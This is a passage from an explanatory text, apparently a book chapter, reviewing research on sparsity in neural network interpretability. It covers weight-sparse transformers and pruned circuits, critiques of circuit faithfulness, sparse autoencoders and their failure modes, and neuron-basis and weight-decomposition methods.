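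Zhang suggests that pruning comes too late, because it removes weights from a computation that dense training has already organised. Training under a limit on the number of weights could organise the computation around that limit from the start. Zhang didn't train the picture classifier this way, but researchers have tried it with language models.

### Training with few connections

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers, the design behind most language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each token. Each position in the list is called a residual channel. Attention heads update a token's list with information from earlier tokens, and neurons update it by combining that token's own channels.

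In a dense transformer with 2,048 channels, every neuron reads from and writes to every channel. Training can therefore spread a concept such as "inside a string" across hundreds of channels that also carry other concepts. When most weights must be zero, spreading a concept out uses more of the few nonzero weights. A neuron needs ten weights to read all of a concept that occupies ten channels, but only one if the concept has a channel to itself.

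The training procedure repeats these steps:

1. Update all the weights in the usual way, including those currently at zero.
2. In each weight matrix, keep the weights with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero.
3. Lower the share of weights to keep, from 100% at the start to the target (1 in 1,000 for the sparsest models) about halfway through training.

Weights set to zero still receive updates, so a removed connection can return if its weight grows large enough to displace another. Like best-subset selection, the rule limits the number of nonzero weights but not their total size. Gao and colleagues also tried a smoother penalty on the number of nonzero weights, but it gave slightly worse predictions at every sparsity level.

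Training finds the sparsity pattern, but the researchers choose the sparsity level and require every matrix to keep the same fraction of its weights. This requirement is an assumption about structure, like the groups in a group lasso, and they didn't derive it from the data. It means training can't move connections from a matrix that needs fewer to one that needs more.

They also set the limit on activations by hand, and made most neurons keep at least four nonzero weights on each side so that these neurons stay in use. The models include a dense table of which token tends to follow which, so that the sparse weights don't have to store this information. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) instead limits the number of active neurons and leaves the weights dense.

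### Isolating a circuit

Gao and colleagues trained their models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a program. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. In another, it has to write either ".add" or "+=" after a variable's name, depending on whether the program created the variable as a set or as a string.

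For each task, the researchers pruned the trained model to find the smallest circuit that could do it. The circuit's nodes are single neurons, single attention channels, and the points where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel. Its edges are the nonzero weights between them. A program chose which nodes to keep by minimizing both the error on the task and the number of nodes, and fixed the rest at their average values. The usual target was a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

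On average, the circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model that predicted code about equally well. When the researchers removed only the circuit from the model, performance on the task became much worse, so the circuits were necessary for the tasks as well as sufficient.

Sparse models tend to have smaller circuits when size is measured by the number of edges. If ten nodes in one layer feed ten in the next, a dense model has 100 edges between them, while a sparse model may have only a few. This is why the circuits in Zhang's pruned image classifiers had fewer weights but not fewer nodes.

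### Closing a quotation mark

The circuit for closing a string works in two stages and has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough for a reader to follow them all.

Two neurons in the first layer respond to the token that opens the string. One is positive for either kind of quotation mark, so it detects quotes. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one, so it tells the two apart.

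In a later layer, an attention head copies the quote type to the end of the string. The head takes a weighted average of values from earlier tokens, where each weight depends on how well that token's "key" matches the current token's "query". The key comes from the quote detector, so most of the weight goes to the opening quote, whatever the string contains. The value comes from the type neuron. If the opening quote gets 95% of the weight, its value is +1 for a double quote or −1 for a single one, and the other tokens have values near zero, then the average is about +0.95 or −0.95. A positive average makes the model more likely to close the string with a double quote, and a negative average makes a single quote more likely.

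This circuit uses nine of the 41 edges that connect the two neurons and the head's two channels to the rest of the model. Someone who wanted to know everything these parts do would have to check the other 32 as well. Gao and colleagues looked at the nodes' behaviour on the rest of the training data and found that some, but not all, had the same single meaning there.

### A circuit that predicts a failure

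Another task is to close a list with one bracket if it is flat, or with two if it contains another list. The circuit for this task uses three steps:

1. A channel detects opening brackets.
2. An attention head averages this signal over all the tokens so far and uses the result as a measure of how deeply the lists are nested.
3. Another head turns the measure into a yes-or-no answer. If it is above a threshold, the model closes two brackets.

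Averaging is a poor way to count brackets because one opening bracket among 10 tokens gives the same average, 0.1, as two among 20. The researchers therefore predicted that a long nested list would dilute the signal and lead the model to close only one bracket. The prediction held, even in the full model before pruning, and very long lists caused the same mistake in dense models of similar ability. They also made the model close two brackets on a flat list by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before it.

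This is better evidence of descriptive accuracy than the pruned circuit's low loss. The pruning program optimized for low loss on the original examples and used no information about the long lists or the misleading comments.

The bracket circuit is harder to isolate than the quotation circuit. 283 edges connect its six channels to the rest of the model, and the researchers left out parts with another 1,217 edges because they seemed redundant. They doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without examples of the task. The same may be true of a third circuit, which tracks whether a variable is a set or a string. One head copies the variable's name to the place where the program creates the variable, and a later head uses the name to find that place and retrieve the type.

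Gao and colleagues chose these three circuits because they looked simple, and each took about a day to interpret. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that large parts of the sparse models' computation remain uninterpreted.

### What sparsity costs

For a model of fixed total size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Gao and colleagues improved both by making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same. A wider model has fewer connections per neuron and more possible patterns of nonzero weights, which they measure in bits much as Huang and colleagues do. Training on more text improved the models' predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

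The sparsity level that gives the smallest circuits may not give the simplest nodes. The researchers also tested whether each node in a circuit could work as a switch with only two values. A switch is easier to explain than a node whose exact value matters, as in the bracket counter. The results were noisy, but at a fixed total size, models with more nonzero weights generally did better on this test.

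Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. Much of this is due to hardware, because graphics chips are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers. The H100 chip can do about 989 trillion of these operations a second, but only about 60 trillion of any other kind. Scattered nonzero weights don't form solid blocks, so it is usually faster to multiply the zeros along with the other weights than to skip them. Training also requires calculating updates for weights that are currently zero.

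Gao and colleagues expect better software to improve efficiency somewhat, but they don't think sparse models of this kind can ever be as efficient as dense ones. They consider it infeasible to train the most capable models this way. The abstract of their 2026 conference version still describes it as a challenge to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters while keeping models interpretable.

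Newer experiments haven't clearly overcome this limit. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained models with about 416 million parameters at sparsity levels from 25% to 90%. They extracted their main circuits from a model with 75% of its weights at zero, leaving roughly 100 million nonzero. But this model only had to learn nine kinds of short logic proof, so it doesn't show that circuits stay readable in a general language model of that size.

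### Linking a sparse model to a dense one

Sparse models might help explain dense ones even if they can't replace them. Gao and colleagues tried this by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one and connecting the two with "bridges". A bridge translates the activations at one point in the dense model into activations at the corresponding point in the sparse model, and back. It works like a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites another network's activations as a sum of a few learned directions, except that the directions are the sparse model's own channels.

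Training penalizes inaccurate translations. It also runs inputs through the first part of one model, across a bridge, and through the rest of the other, and penalizes differences between the resulting predictions and the dense model's.

The researchers then used the sparse model to change the dense model's behaviour. They gave both models a string that opened with a double quote and found the sparse channel that recorded the quote's type. They moved this channel towards its value for a single quote and used the bridge to apply the change to the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote rose steeply. In another test, they tried to make the dense model treat a line beginning with "return" like one beginning with "while", which ends in a colon. The probability of a colon rose, but less steeply.

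These results suggest that the channels in the two models carry related information, but not that the models use the same circuit. The researchers describe the work as preliminary, and both models had only four layers. They hope to train bridged models on narrow but important behaviours, such as deception. This would take less effort than explaining everything a dense model does.

Whether a sparse and a dense model appear to share a mechanism can depend on how researchers compare their circuits, even when they extracted the circuits in the same way. Sheng and Fu compared a dense model with a 75% sparse one by listing the ten highest-scoring attention heads in each. The two lists overlapped heavily when a fixed rule broke ties between heads, but much less when ties were broken at random. When they compared groups of connections instead of heads, the overlap was low, and sometimes close to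 chance.

A cheaper approach is to rewrite a dense model's weights in a sparse form. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replace each weight matrix W with the product of two sparse matrices:

W ≈ AB

This creates a new set of units between A and B, each reading from a few channels and writing to a few others. The model is another example of one that is dense in one basis and approximately sparse in another. Zhang's pruned image classifiers kept their original units, which might explain why their circuits didn't shrink.

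Yan and colleagues rewrote all 48 attention and neuron matrices in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, leaving about 27 million nonzero weights. They compared the result with a model of the same size that they trained to be sparse. The two predicted text about equally well, with losses of 3.44 and 3.45, but the rewriting used 21 million tokens of text and the sparse training used 2.9 billion. These counts exclude the text used to train GPT-2 itself, so the reduction in training text applies only to someone who already has a dense model.

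The two models' circuits were about equally good on two tasks. On the other two, removing the circuits from the model trained to be sparse barely reduced its performance, or even improved it, while removing those from the rewritten model still impaired its performance. But about a third of the sparsely trained model's weights were nonzero, and it had no limit on activations, so its weak circuits provide little evidence about models as sparse as those of Gao and colleagues.

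### Whether the circuits match the model

An explanation is faithful if it matches the model's internal computation as well as its output. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that mean ablation is an imperfect test of faithfulness. Causal scrubbing, a stricter test, requires that performance stay the same when a node's value is swapped for any other value that is equivalent under the explanation. If a node is irrelevant under the explanation, replacing its value with one from any other text must not affect performance either. Gao and colleagues' circuits don't fully meet this standard.

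Jacob Drori found more specific problems in February 2026, when he repeated the experiments with models trained on simple English stories. He used three tasks: choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, choosing "him" or "her" in a sentence with two names, and choosing between a full stop and a question mark. In the two pronoun tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model at the same loss. In the punctuation task, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. Drori counted nodes instead of edges, so the advantage of sparse models doesn't come only from dense models having more edges between the same nodes.

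He then gave the pruning program a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, instead of "he" or "she". The program still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave these words a probability of about 95%. The real task needed only about 10 nodes, which is some reassurance, but the nonsense result shows that pruning can produce a small, accurate circuit for something the model doesn't do.

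Even in the real tasks, pruning changed the roles of some nodes. One node in a punctuation circuit distinguished questions from statements, but in the full model its value at the end of a sentence didn't predict whether the sentence was a question. In a pronoun circuit, an attention head spread its weight evenly over all the tokens, and the circuit could still find the name because it kept only channels that were nearly inactive on all other tokens. In the full model, the same head concentrated on the name, which is an important part of how the model works that a reader of the circuit would miss.

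Some circuits also behaved differently from the model on new sentences. The two-name task uses sentences like "when Leo was tired, Mia helped ...", where the right answer is "him" because it refers to Leo. Drori pruned the model using only pairs of names with opposite genders, so a circuit could answer correctly by either matching the first name's gender or choosing the opposite of the second's. These rules give different answers when both names have the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of same-gender pairs, so it must usually have matched the first name. Drori ran the pruning program from 100 different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss, but many of the resulting circuits were wrong on nearly all the same-gender pairs.

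Part of the problem may come from a step that rescales the model's activations to a standard size. Suppose the activations have a total size of 100 before this step, and a component of 10 favours the right answer. After rescaling to a size of 1, that component is 0.1. If a pruned circuit keeps only 4 of the 10 but reduces the total size to 20, the component becomes 0.2. The circuit is then more confident than before, although it has lost most of the evidence for the right answer. When Drori prevented this by using the full model's scale, the circuits needed many more nodes. They generalised better in his larger model but worse in a smaller one. Zhang used a similar safeguard and found that pruned models' circuits can look misleadingly small without it.

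Drori set the discarded nodes to zero because this usually gave smaller circuits than fixing them at their averages. He later thought that averages might have given more faithful circuits, but with averages, even matching "he" or "she" to a name took about 100 nodes. A stricter test would remove random or deliberately unfavourable selections of the discarded nodes, so that a circuit couldn't depend on the effects of one particular set cancelling out.

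He concludes that the pruning method is flawed, and that his results are weak evidence about whether sparse training itself is promising. A better method might find faithful circuits in the same models, but researchers would then have to check whether those circuits are still smaller than the ones in dense models. This criticism applies less to the bracket counter's failures, because Gao and colleagues confirmed them in a model they hadn't pruned.

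### Interpreting one weight at a time

A way to avoid the pruning problem is to leave the model whole and study its weights separately. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, ask whether a short description can identify the text on which a weight matters. For each weight, their program follows these steps:

1. Set the weight to zero and record where the model's predictions change most.
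2. Show those passages to another language model, which writes up to 100 candidate rules, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'".
3. Restore the weight only where a rule applies, and measure how much of the damage this repairs.
4. Restore it only where the rule does *not* apply, and measure the repair again.

The researchers call the two repairs recovery and inverse, and combine them into one score:

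score = the smaller of recovery and (1 − inverse)

Suppose removing a weight raises the model's loss by 10 units. Restoring it only where the rule applies leaves 2 units of that increase, so the recovery is 80%. Restoring it only where the rule doesn't apply leaves 9 units, so the inverse is 10%. The score is the smaller of the recovery and 100% minus the inverse, which here is 80%. A weight counts as interpretable if its score is at least 75% and the rule applies to no more than half of the text. Without the limit on how much text the rule covers, a rule that always applied would get a perfect score.

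The researchers tested each rule on new text because it might fit only the passages it was based on. In their strictest test, a weight passed only if it had a high average score across ten new samples and reliably scored above a baseline for weights with no interpretation. The percentages cover only nonzero weights.

| Model | Training text | Original text | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
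| Sparse | Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse | Simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense | Simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense | General text | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The Python model comes from Gao and colleagues, and the two story models come from Drori. The story models give the fairest comparison because they share a design and training text but differ in sparsity. The sparse model's rate is less than twice the dense model's on the original text, but more than six times as high in the strictest test. Much of what looked interpretable in the dense models depended on the sample of text.

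The difference is partly due to how much single weights matter. Few weights in the dense models had a large effect when removed, and it is hard to describe when a weight matters if its effect is small everywhere. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the high-impact weights passed the strictest test. The rates also varied with the language model that wrote the rules, by up to about 30 percentage points in some tests, but the order of the four models stayed the same.

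One neuron in the Python model responded to numbers. Some of its nine nonzero input weights mattered for single-digit numbers, and others for numbers with two or three digits. Someone who looked only at the neuron's activity would have labelled it "detects digits" and missed this difference between the weights.

Even in the Python model, 85% of the nonzero weights failed the strictest test. Some of these weights may have a clear role that the rules can't easily express, because nearly all the rules concern one token or its immediate neighbours. No rule depended on whether a string was still open, for example. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, such as at the word "import", and not how it changes the prediction there.

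## Sparse descriptions of networks that are not sparse

Existing language models usually have dense weights and dense activations. But dense data can have a short description in terms of a different set of building blocks, as the recording of the tone and the click did once the set included both samples and waves. Nobody knows in advance which building blocks to use for a language model, so a program has to learn them from the model's activations.

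### Learning a list of directions

Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, represents each token as a list of 2,304 numbers, called an activation. Many researchers assume that each concept has its own direction in this 2,304-dimensional space, and that an activation is the sum of the directions for the concepts present. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives the example of the token "Canada", whose activation might be the sum of the directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". A model can represent far more concepts than an activation has numbers if the directions are nearly perpendicular and only a few concepts are present at once.

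Sparse coding is a method for finding such directions. For each activation x, it looks for the directions d₁, …, dₘ and the amounts z₁, …, zₘ that minimise

‖x − (z₁d₁ + … + zₘdₘ)‖² + λ × (z₁ + … + zₘ)

The directions are the same for all activations, and the amounts can't be negative. If the directions were fixed, this would be a separate lasso for each activation, with the directions as predictors and the amounts as coefficients. Sparse coding also adjusts the directions to minimize the average lasso objective over all activations. Each direction must have length 1, because otherwise the program could double every direction and halve every amount, which would lower the penalty without changing the description.

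Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace today's methods back to 1990s research on sparse coding. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field applied sparse coding to small patches of photographs, and it learned local, edge-like patterns similar to those Pellegrini and Biroli later obtained by pruning.

A sparse autoencoder is a faster approximation. Instead of solving a new lasso for every activation, it estimates the amounts with a single network layer:

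z = g(Wx + b)

Training determines W, b and the directions together, and the function g sets most of the results to zero. Designs differ mainly in g. The ReLU design sets negative values to zero and relies on the penalty to make the amounts sparse. TopK keeps the k largest values for each token, so the researcher sets the sparsity level directly. BatchTopK keeps an average of k values per token across a batch, and JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each direction. The list of directions is commonly 32 times as long as the activation, which gives 73,728 directions for Gemma-2-2B.

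### Two concepts that become one

Suppose concepts A and B have perpendicular directions a and b, each of length 1. If the concepts always occur separately, every activation is either a or b. A list containing both directions describes each activation exactly with an amount of 1, and no other pair of directions can do this with as low a sparsity penalty.

If A and B always occur together in equal amounts, every activation is a + b, with length √2, or about 1.41. Describing it with two separate directions takes an amount of 1 in each, so the penalty is proportional to 2. A single merged direction, (a + b)/√2, describes it just as exactly with an amount of 1.41, so the penalty merges the two concepts.

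Merging A and B requires only that their strengths have a fixed ratio. If B always occurs at half the strength of A, the comparison is 1.12 for the merged direction against 1.5 for two separate ones. If the two strengths vary independently, one direction can't fit every activation, and keeping A and B separate reduces the error. Whether a sparse autoencoder finds A and B therefore depends on how the training text combines them. If the ratio never varies, the activations contain no evidence that there are two concepts, even if a later layer uses them for different purposes.

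A long enough list can also merge independent concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that represents three colours and three shapes. With a list of six directions, one for each colour and each shape, a blue square needs two active directions. With a list of nine, one for each combination, it needs only one. The longer list gives sparser, equally accurate descriptions, but a reader has to work out from nine entries that the network represents colour and shape.

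### Too few directions at a time

Researchers usually treat the sparsity level of an autoencoder as a trade-off between having fewer active directions and reconstructing the input accurately. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that the wrong level also produces wrong directions.

The reason is clearest when concept B occurs only with A and the autoencoder can use only one direction per token. With the true directions a and b, it must omit one whenever both concepts are present, which gives a squared error of 1. If it replaces b with the merged direction, it can reconstruct every activation exactly. The limit therefore favours a list with no direction for B alone.

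They tested this on artificial activations built from 50 concepts with perpendicular directions. The concepts were correlated at random, and an average of 11 were present at once. Autoencoders with a sparsity level of 11 learned the true directions. At a level of 18, they learned many of the true directions but mixed others together. At a level of 5, mixing affected every learned direction. Yet at that level the trained autoencoder had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for one that used the true directions, so choosing between them by reconstruction error would mean rejecting the correct one.

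Chanin and Garriga-Alonso proved that when the level is too low, training moves an autoencoder away from the true directions even if it starts there. In another test, an autoencoder whose level started at 20 and was lowered to 11 learned the true directions, but one whose level started at 2 and was raised to 11 never fully learned them.

A learned direction wrongly includes a little of every concept that tends to occur with its own, and a negative amount of every concept that tends not to. A direction for "French poetry" could include a negative amount of "Harry Potter" because the two rarely appear together. If an engineer amplified this direction to change the model's behaviour, the model might receive a combination of concepts that never occurred in training.

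The true level is unknown in a real language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest measuring how similar the learned directions are to one another. Mixed directions share components, which makes them more alike. In the artificial data, the average similarity was lowest at the true level of 11. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply once the level fell below about 200. Across more than 100 tasks, the autoencoders also detected known concepts best at a level of around 200. Many published autoencoders have levels below 100.

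This measure is better at ruling out low levels than at finding the best one, because the curve for one layer of Gemma was almost flat over a wide range. At a level of 750, some directions seemed to be active too often and others too rarely, so there may be no single level that suits them all.

Some designs adapt the level to the data. JumpReLU can do this because each direction has its own threshold, and in the artificial test it reached a level close to 11 across a wide range of penalties. Another design, AFA, adds directions until their combined length is close to that of the activation, so the number of active directions can vary by token. Its levels are usually much higher than researchers consider practical. Even 200 active directions are a lot to read for one token, so the level that fits the data may be too high for a person to use.

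### Concepts that are not single directions

An autoencoder can also be built on wrong assumptions about how a network arranges its concepts. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) worked out which arrangements each autoencoder design can detect.

In the ReLU and JumpReLU designs, each learned direction is active on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose three concepts lie at positions 1, 2 and 3 on a line. A direction that becomes active between 1 and 2 is also active at 3, so no direction can be active for the middle concept alone. TopK is more flexible because whether a direction is active also depends on the other directions, but it separates concepts by angle, and these three all lie at the same angle. It also uses the same number of directions for every token, although some concepts need more dimensions than others. The days of the week, for example, form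 a circle in two dimensions in some language models.

In one experiment, Hindupur and colleagues trained autoencoders on artificial clusters of points, with each cluster standing for a concept. They used the F1 score to measure how well a single direction identified a cluster. The score is 1 if the direction is active on every point in the cluster and no others. ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders scored 1 on a cluster that a straight line could separate from the rest, but at most 0.5 on a cluster that no straight line could separate. In another experiment, the clusters had between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK autoencoders explained 80% of the variation within a cluster only when k was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions.

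The researchers designed SpaDE to deal with both problems. It compares each activation with a set of reference points and gives each point a share based on its squared distance from the activation. The shares add up to 1, and those of distant points are exactly zero. With reference points at 1, 2 and 3 and suitable scaling, an activation at 2.1 gets shares of 0, 0.9 and 0.1, which reproduce it exactly (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 2.1). *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes this as treating concepts as points instead of directions. Any description made from such points lies between them, whereas a direction can extend indefinitely.

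SpaDE scored 1 on both kinds of cluster. On the activations of an image model shown photographs from ten classes, its directions were the most specific to single classes, and it identified a few classes perfectly. But SpaDE also relies on an assumption about the data, that distance separates the concepts. If it is too sparse, it can split one concept into several special cases. The experiments also used concepts that never occur together, whereas several concepts are present at the word "Canada". Hindupur and colleagues present SpaDE as an example of fitting the design to the data, not as the best design for every network.

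### The order of the words

A standard sparse autoencoder ignores the order of the tokens. Its objective adds up a separate error and penalty for each token, so shuffling all the activations before training would not change the objective. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager et al., 2025) shows that this amounts to assuming that the concepts at one token are independent of those at every other, and that the number of concepts present doesn't tend to change as a text goes on.

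Neither of these assumptions held in tests on two language models. Activations at later positions in a text took more dimensions to describe, and the preceding 500 tokens explained up to 80% of the variance in a token's activation. If the autoencoder is allowed too few active directions for the later tokens, it may describe two very similar activations with different sets of directions, and a reader won't see that they are related.

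Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, has two steps:

1. Use attention over the earlier tokens to estimate the predictable part of the current activation.
2. Describe what is left with an ordinary sparse autoencoder.

On Gemma-2-2B, this explained 73% to 79% of the variance, depending on the kind of text, about the same as BatchTopK. But the predictable part contained information that ordinary autoencoders largely missed. In stories, the predictable part was similar for words from the same event, whereas ordinary autoencoders mostly grouped identical words. In "The old man the boat", where "man" is a verb, it matched the correct reading, while the ordinary autoencoders matched the misleading one.

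Lubana and colleagues also tested whether changing the predictable part would change the model's behaviour. They gave the model a long sequence of words produced by a random walk on a network of nine words, and the model had to learn the network from the sequence. When they replaced the current word's representation with another word's, the model's predictions moved to the new word's neighbours for four of the nine words. None of the other representations they tried had this effect.

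This is useful evidence that the structure of the data matters, but the method gives up some sparsity to capture it. The predictable part has no limit on its number of active directions, so a reader has to study it through maps of similarity instead of a short list of concepts. The researchers assume that what remains after the prediction is independent from token to token, and acknowledge that this may be false too. In a late layer of a Llama model, the sparse part came to account for most of the description during training. The assumptions behind ordinary sparse autoencoders may therefore be right for late layers, where a model is preparing its next word.

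### No single list

Researchers once hoped that a large enough autoencoder would find the true list of a network's concepts. Leask and colleagues tested whether the lists that autoencoders find are complete and whether their entries can be broken down further. They trained eight autoencoders on GPT-2 Small, each with between 768 and 98,304 directions.

To test whether the 768-entry list was complete, researchers added directions to it from the 1,536-entry list. Adding a direction unlike any existing entry usually improved the reconstruction, so the smaller list was missing information. The larger list had 657 such directions, including one for the phrase "make sure". Adding a direction that resembled an existing entry usually made the reconstruction worse, because the same information then appeared twice.

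The researchers tested whether the entries could be divided further by training a second sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of a larger one. The second autoencoder represented the direction for Albert Einstein as a sum of directions for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the matching whole from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variation in the original directions, so an entry may contain more than its listed parts.

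Leask and colleagues recommend trying sparse autoencoders of several sizes and choosing one that suits the task. Someone who wants to detect mentions of Einstein may prefer the combined direction, while someone studying how a model represents nationality may prefer the parts. This is a reasonable defence of the method as a practical tool, but accepting it means giving up the claim that the network alone determines the list of directions.

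### A comparison with random directions

Even the right list length and sparsity level may not be enough. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations of 100 numbers each from 3,200 concepts, with an average of 20 concepts present at a time. They gave four autoencoder designs the correct list length and sparsity level.

When all the concepts were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of the true directions and the other three designs recovered almost none. BatchTopK came close to only three of the 3,200, although it explained about 67% of the variance. When some concepts were much more common than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7% to 9%. All four explained about 71% of the variance, and the directions they found belonged almost entirely to the most common concepts. A rare concept contributes little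 to the average error, so an autoencoder can leave it out and still keep that error low.

The researchers then asked whether the usual tests could distinguish a properly trained autoencoder from a partly random one. They used activations from Gemma-2-2B and three baselines. The first baseline fixed its directions at random values. The second instead fixed W, which determines when each direction is active, at random values. The third let the directions move only a limited distance from their random starting points. The table shows the main results on a scale where 1 is best.

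| Test | Trained autoencoders | Partly random baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Whether descriptions of the directions predict when they are active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts from a few directions | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted changes to the model's behaviour | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These results are stronger evidence against the tests than against the autoencoders, which is also how Korznikov and colleagues interpret them. A high score can't establish that an autoencoder has found a network's own concepts if a partly random one scores nearly as well. But the results don't show that trained autoencoders learn nothing, because each baseline still trained the parts that weren't frozen. The third could learn quite a lot. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions, where 1 means identical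 and 0 means perpendicular, but a direction could still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a concept that was perpendicular to it at the start.

### Sparse circuits in the original neurons

Finding small circuits may not require a learned list. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that researchers underestimated the model's own neurons because they looked at them in the wrong place.

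A layer of neurons calculates an activation for each neuron, then mixes these activations to produce its output. Earlier studies compared sparse autoencoders with the individual numbers in the output. In Llama 3.1 8B, one active neuron can affect all 4,096 of these numbers, so a computation that uses a single neuron can look dense in the output. The neurons are a more natural basis because the network applies a nonlinear function to each one separately, whereas there is no reason for a concept to correspond to one particular number in the output.

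They tested this on subject–verb agreement. For example, after "The secretaries near the cars", the model should give "have" a higher probability than "has". They used 300 pairs of sentences to rank the neurons by their effect on the relative probability of the two verbs. They then tested the resulting circuits on 40 new pairs, with everything outside the circuit fixed at its average value. Circuits made of neurons were about a hundred times smaller than circuits made of output numbers, but somewhat larger than those made of autoencoder directions.

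A better ranking method closed the remaining gap. The original method estimates a neuron's effect by moving its value in small steps from its value on one sentence of a pair to its value on the other, which is slow and can be imprecise. The new method, RelP, temporarily treats the nonlinear parts of the model as fixed, so it needs only one calculation per sentence. With this ranking, about 200 neurons were enough to preserve nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb, and removing them eliminated nearly all of it. This total counts a neuron twice if it matters at two tokens.

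Using neurons also avoids a problem with autoencoders, whose reconstructions leave an unexplained error that may affect the result, and it requires no new training. In a second task, the model had to identify the state a city is in and then that state's capital. The researchers found small sets of neurons for separate steps and changed the model's answer by adjusting them.

However, the neurons in a small circuit aren't necessarily easy to understand. A neuron may help with verb agreement and also respond to unrelated things in other text, which is the problem sparse autoencoders were meant to solve. The agreement sentences also follow a few fixed templates. Fixing the rest of the model at its average values raises the same doubts about faithfulness as it does in models trained with sparse weights.

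### A language model with known neurons

Artificial data let researchers check learned directions against the true ones, but they may not resemble the activity of a real language model. As a compromise, Korznikov and colleagues built the Sparse Transformer, a language model trained on simple children's stories. Each of its five layers has 8,192 neurons, of which at most eight are active on any token. Each layer's output is therefore a sum of at most eight known directions, which is the kind of description sparse autoencoders are designed to find.

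The researchers first checked that the neurons were interpretable. For each of 100 neurons, a language model wrote a description based on the passages where the neuron was most active, then used the description to predict whether the neuron was active in new passages. It was right 87% of the time. For neurons in a dense model that predicted text equally well, the figure was 61%, and for neurons in a dense model with equally wide layers it was 67%. Random guessing would give 50%.

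Individual predictions also needed few neurons. In one example, the model gave "eat" a 98% probability of following "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to". A circuit of 11 neurons preserved 95% of that probability. One of them responded to hunger, and setting it to a strongly negative value made "eat" much less likely and verbs such as "spin" more likely. In 14 of 15 other examples, a circuit of at most 50 neurons was enough, and the median size was 12.

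The researchers then used the middle layer to compare two methods of finding directions, a sparse autoencoder and a transcoder. The autoencoder saw only the layer's output, while the transcoder, which has a similar design, learned to predict that output from the layer's input. Both had the correct list length and a TopK limit of eight. The average cosine similarity between each true direction and the closest learned one was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the autoencoder. A list of 8,192 random directions would score about 0.24, so both methods found real information, but neither recovered the neurons exactly.

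The Transcoder probably has an advantage because the input helps show which neuron produced which part of the output. If two neurons are always active together, as in the example of A and B, nothing in the output alone leads an autoencoder to separate them. TopK recovered the concepts in the artificial data almost perfectly, but those concepts were independent and equally common, and the neurons of a trained language model may be neither.

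The Sparse Transformer also trained a smaller dense layer to imitate a sparse one, and each dense neuron combined about 150 of the sparse neurons. This result supports the idea that dense models compress many concepts into fewer units, but it doesn't prove that ordinary dense models start from a similar set of clean concepts.

Limiting the number of active neurons makes predictions worse, but a wider layer can compensate. A formula fitted to 35 versions of the model suggests that cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 requires layers about 2.3 times as wide to predict text equally well. That increase in width looks modest, although nobody knows whether the formula holds beyond small models trained on children's stories.

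### A sparse basis for the weights

Parameter decomposition aims to describe the weights themselves more simply. It expresses a weight matrix as a sum of components, each of which reads one direction in the input and writes one direction in the output. For example, a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix whose weights all equal 1 has no zeros, but a single component describes it completely. That component adds up the inputs and sends the total to every output.

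The aim is to split the network's weights into components so that the model needs only a few of them for any one input. In VPD, a learned selector identifies the components that matter for each input. Training requires all the components to add up to the original weights, and the model's output to stay the same when the unselected components are switched off. Two components could then be separate even if they are usually active together, as long as the model needs them on different inputs.

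Sparse Weight Decomposition, the method that Yan and colleagues used to rewrite GPT-2's matrices in the form W ≈ AB, doesn't use a selector. For a fixed number of nonzero entries in A and B, it minimises the average of

‖hW − hAB‖²

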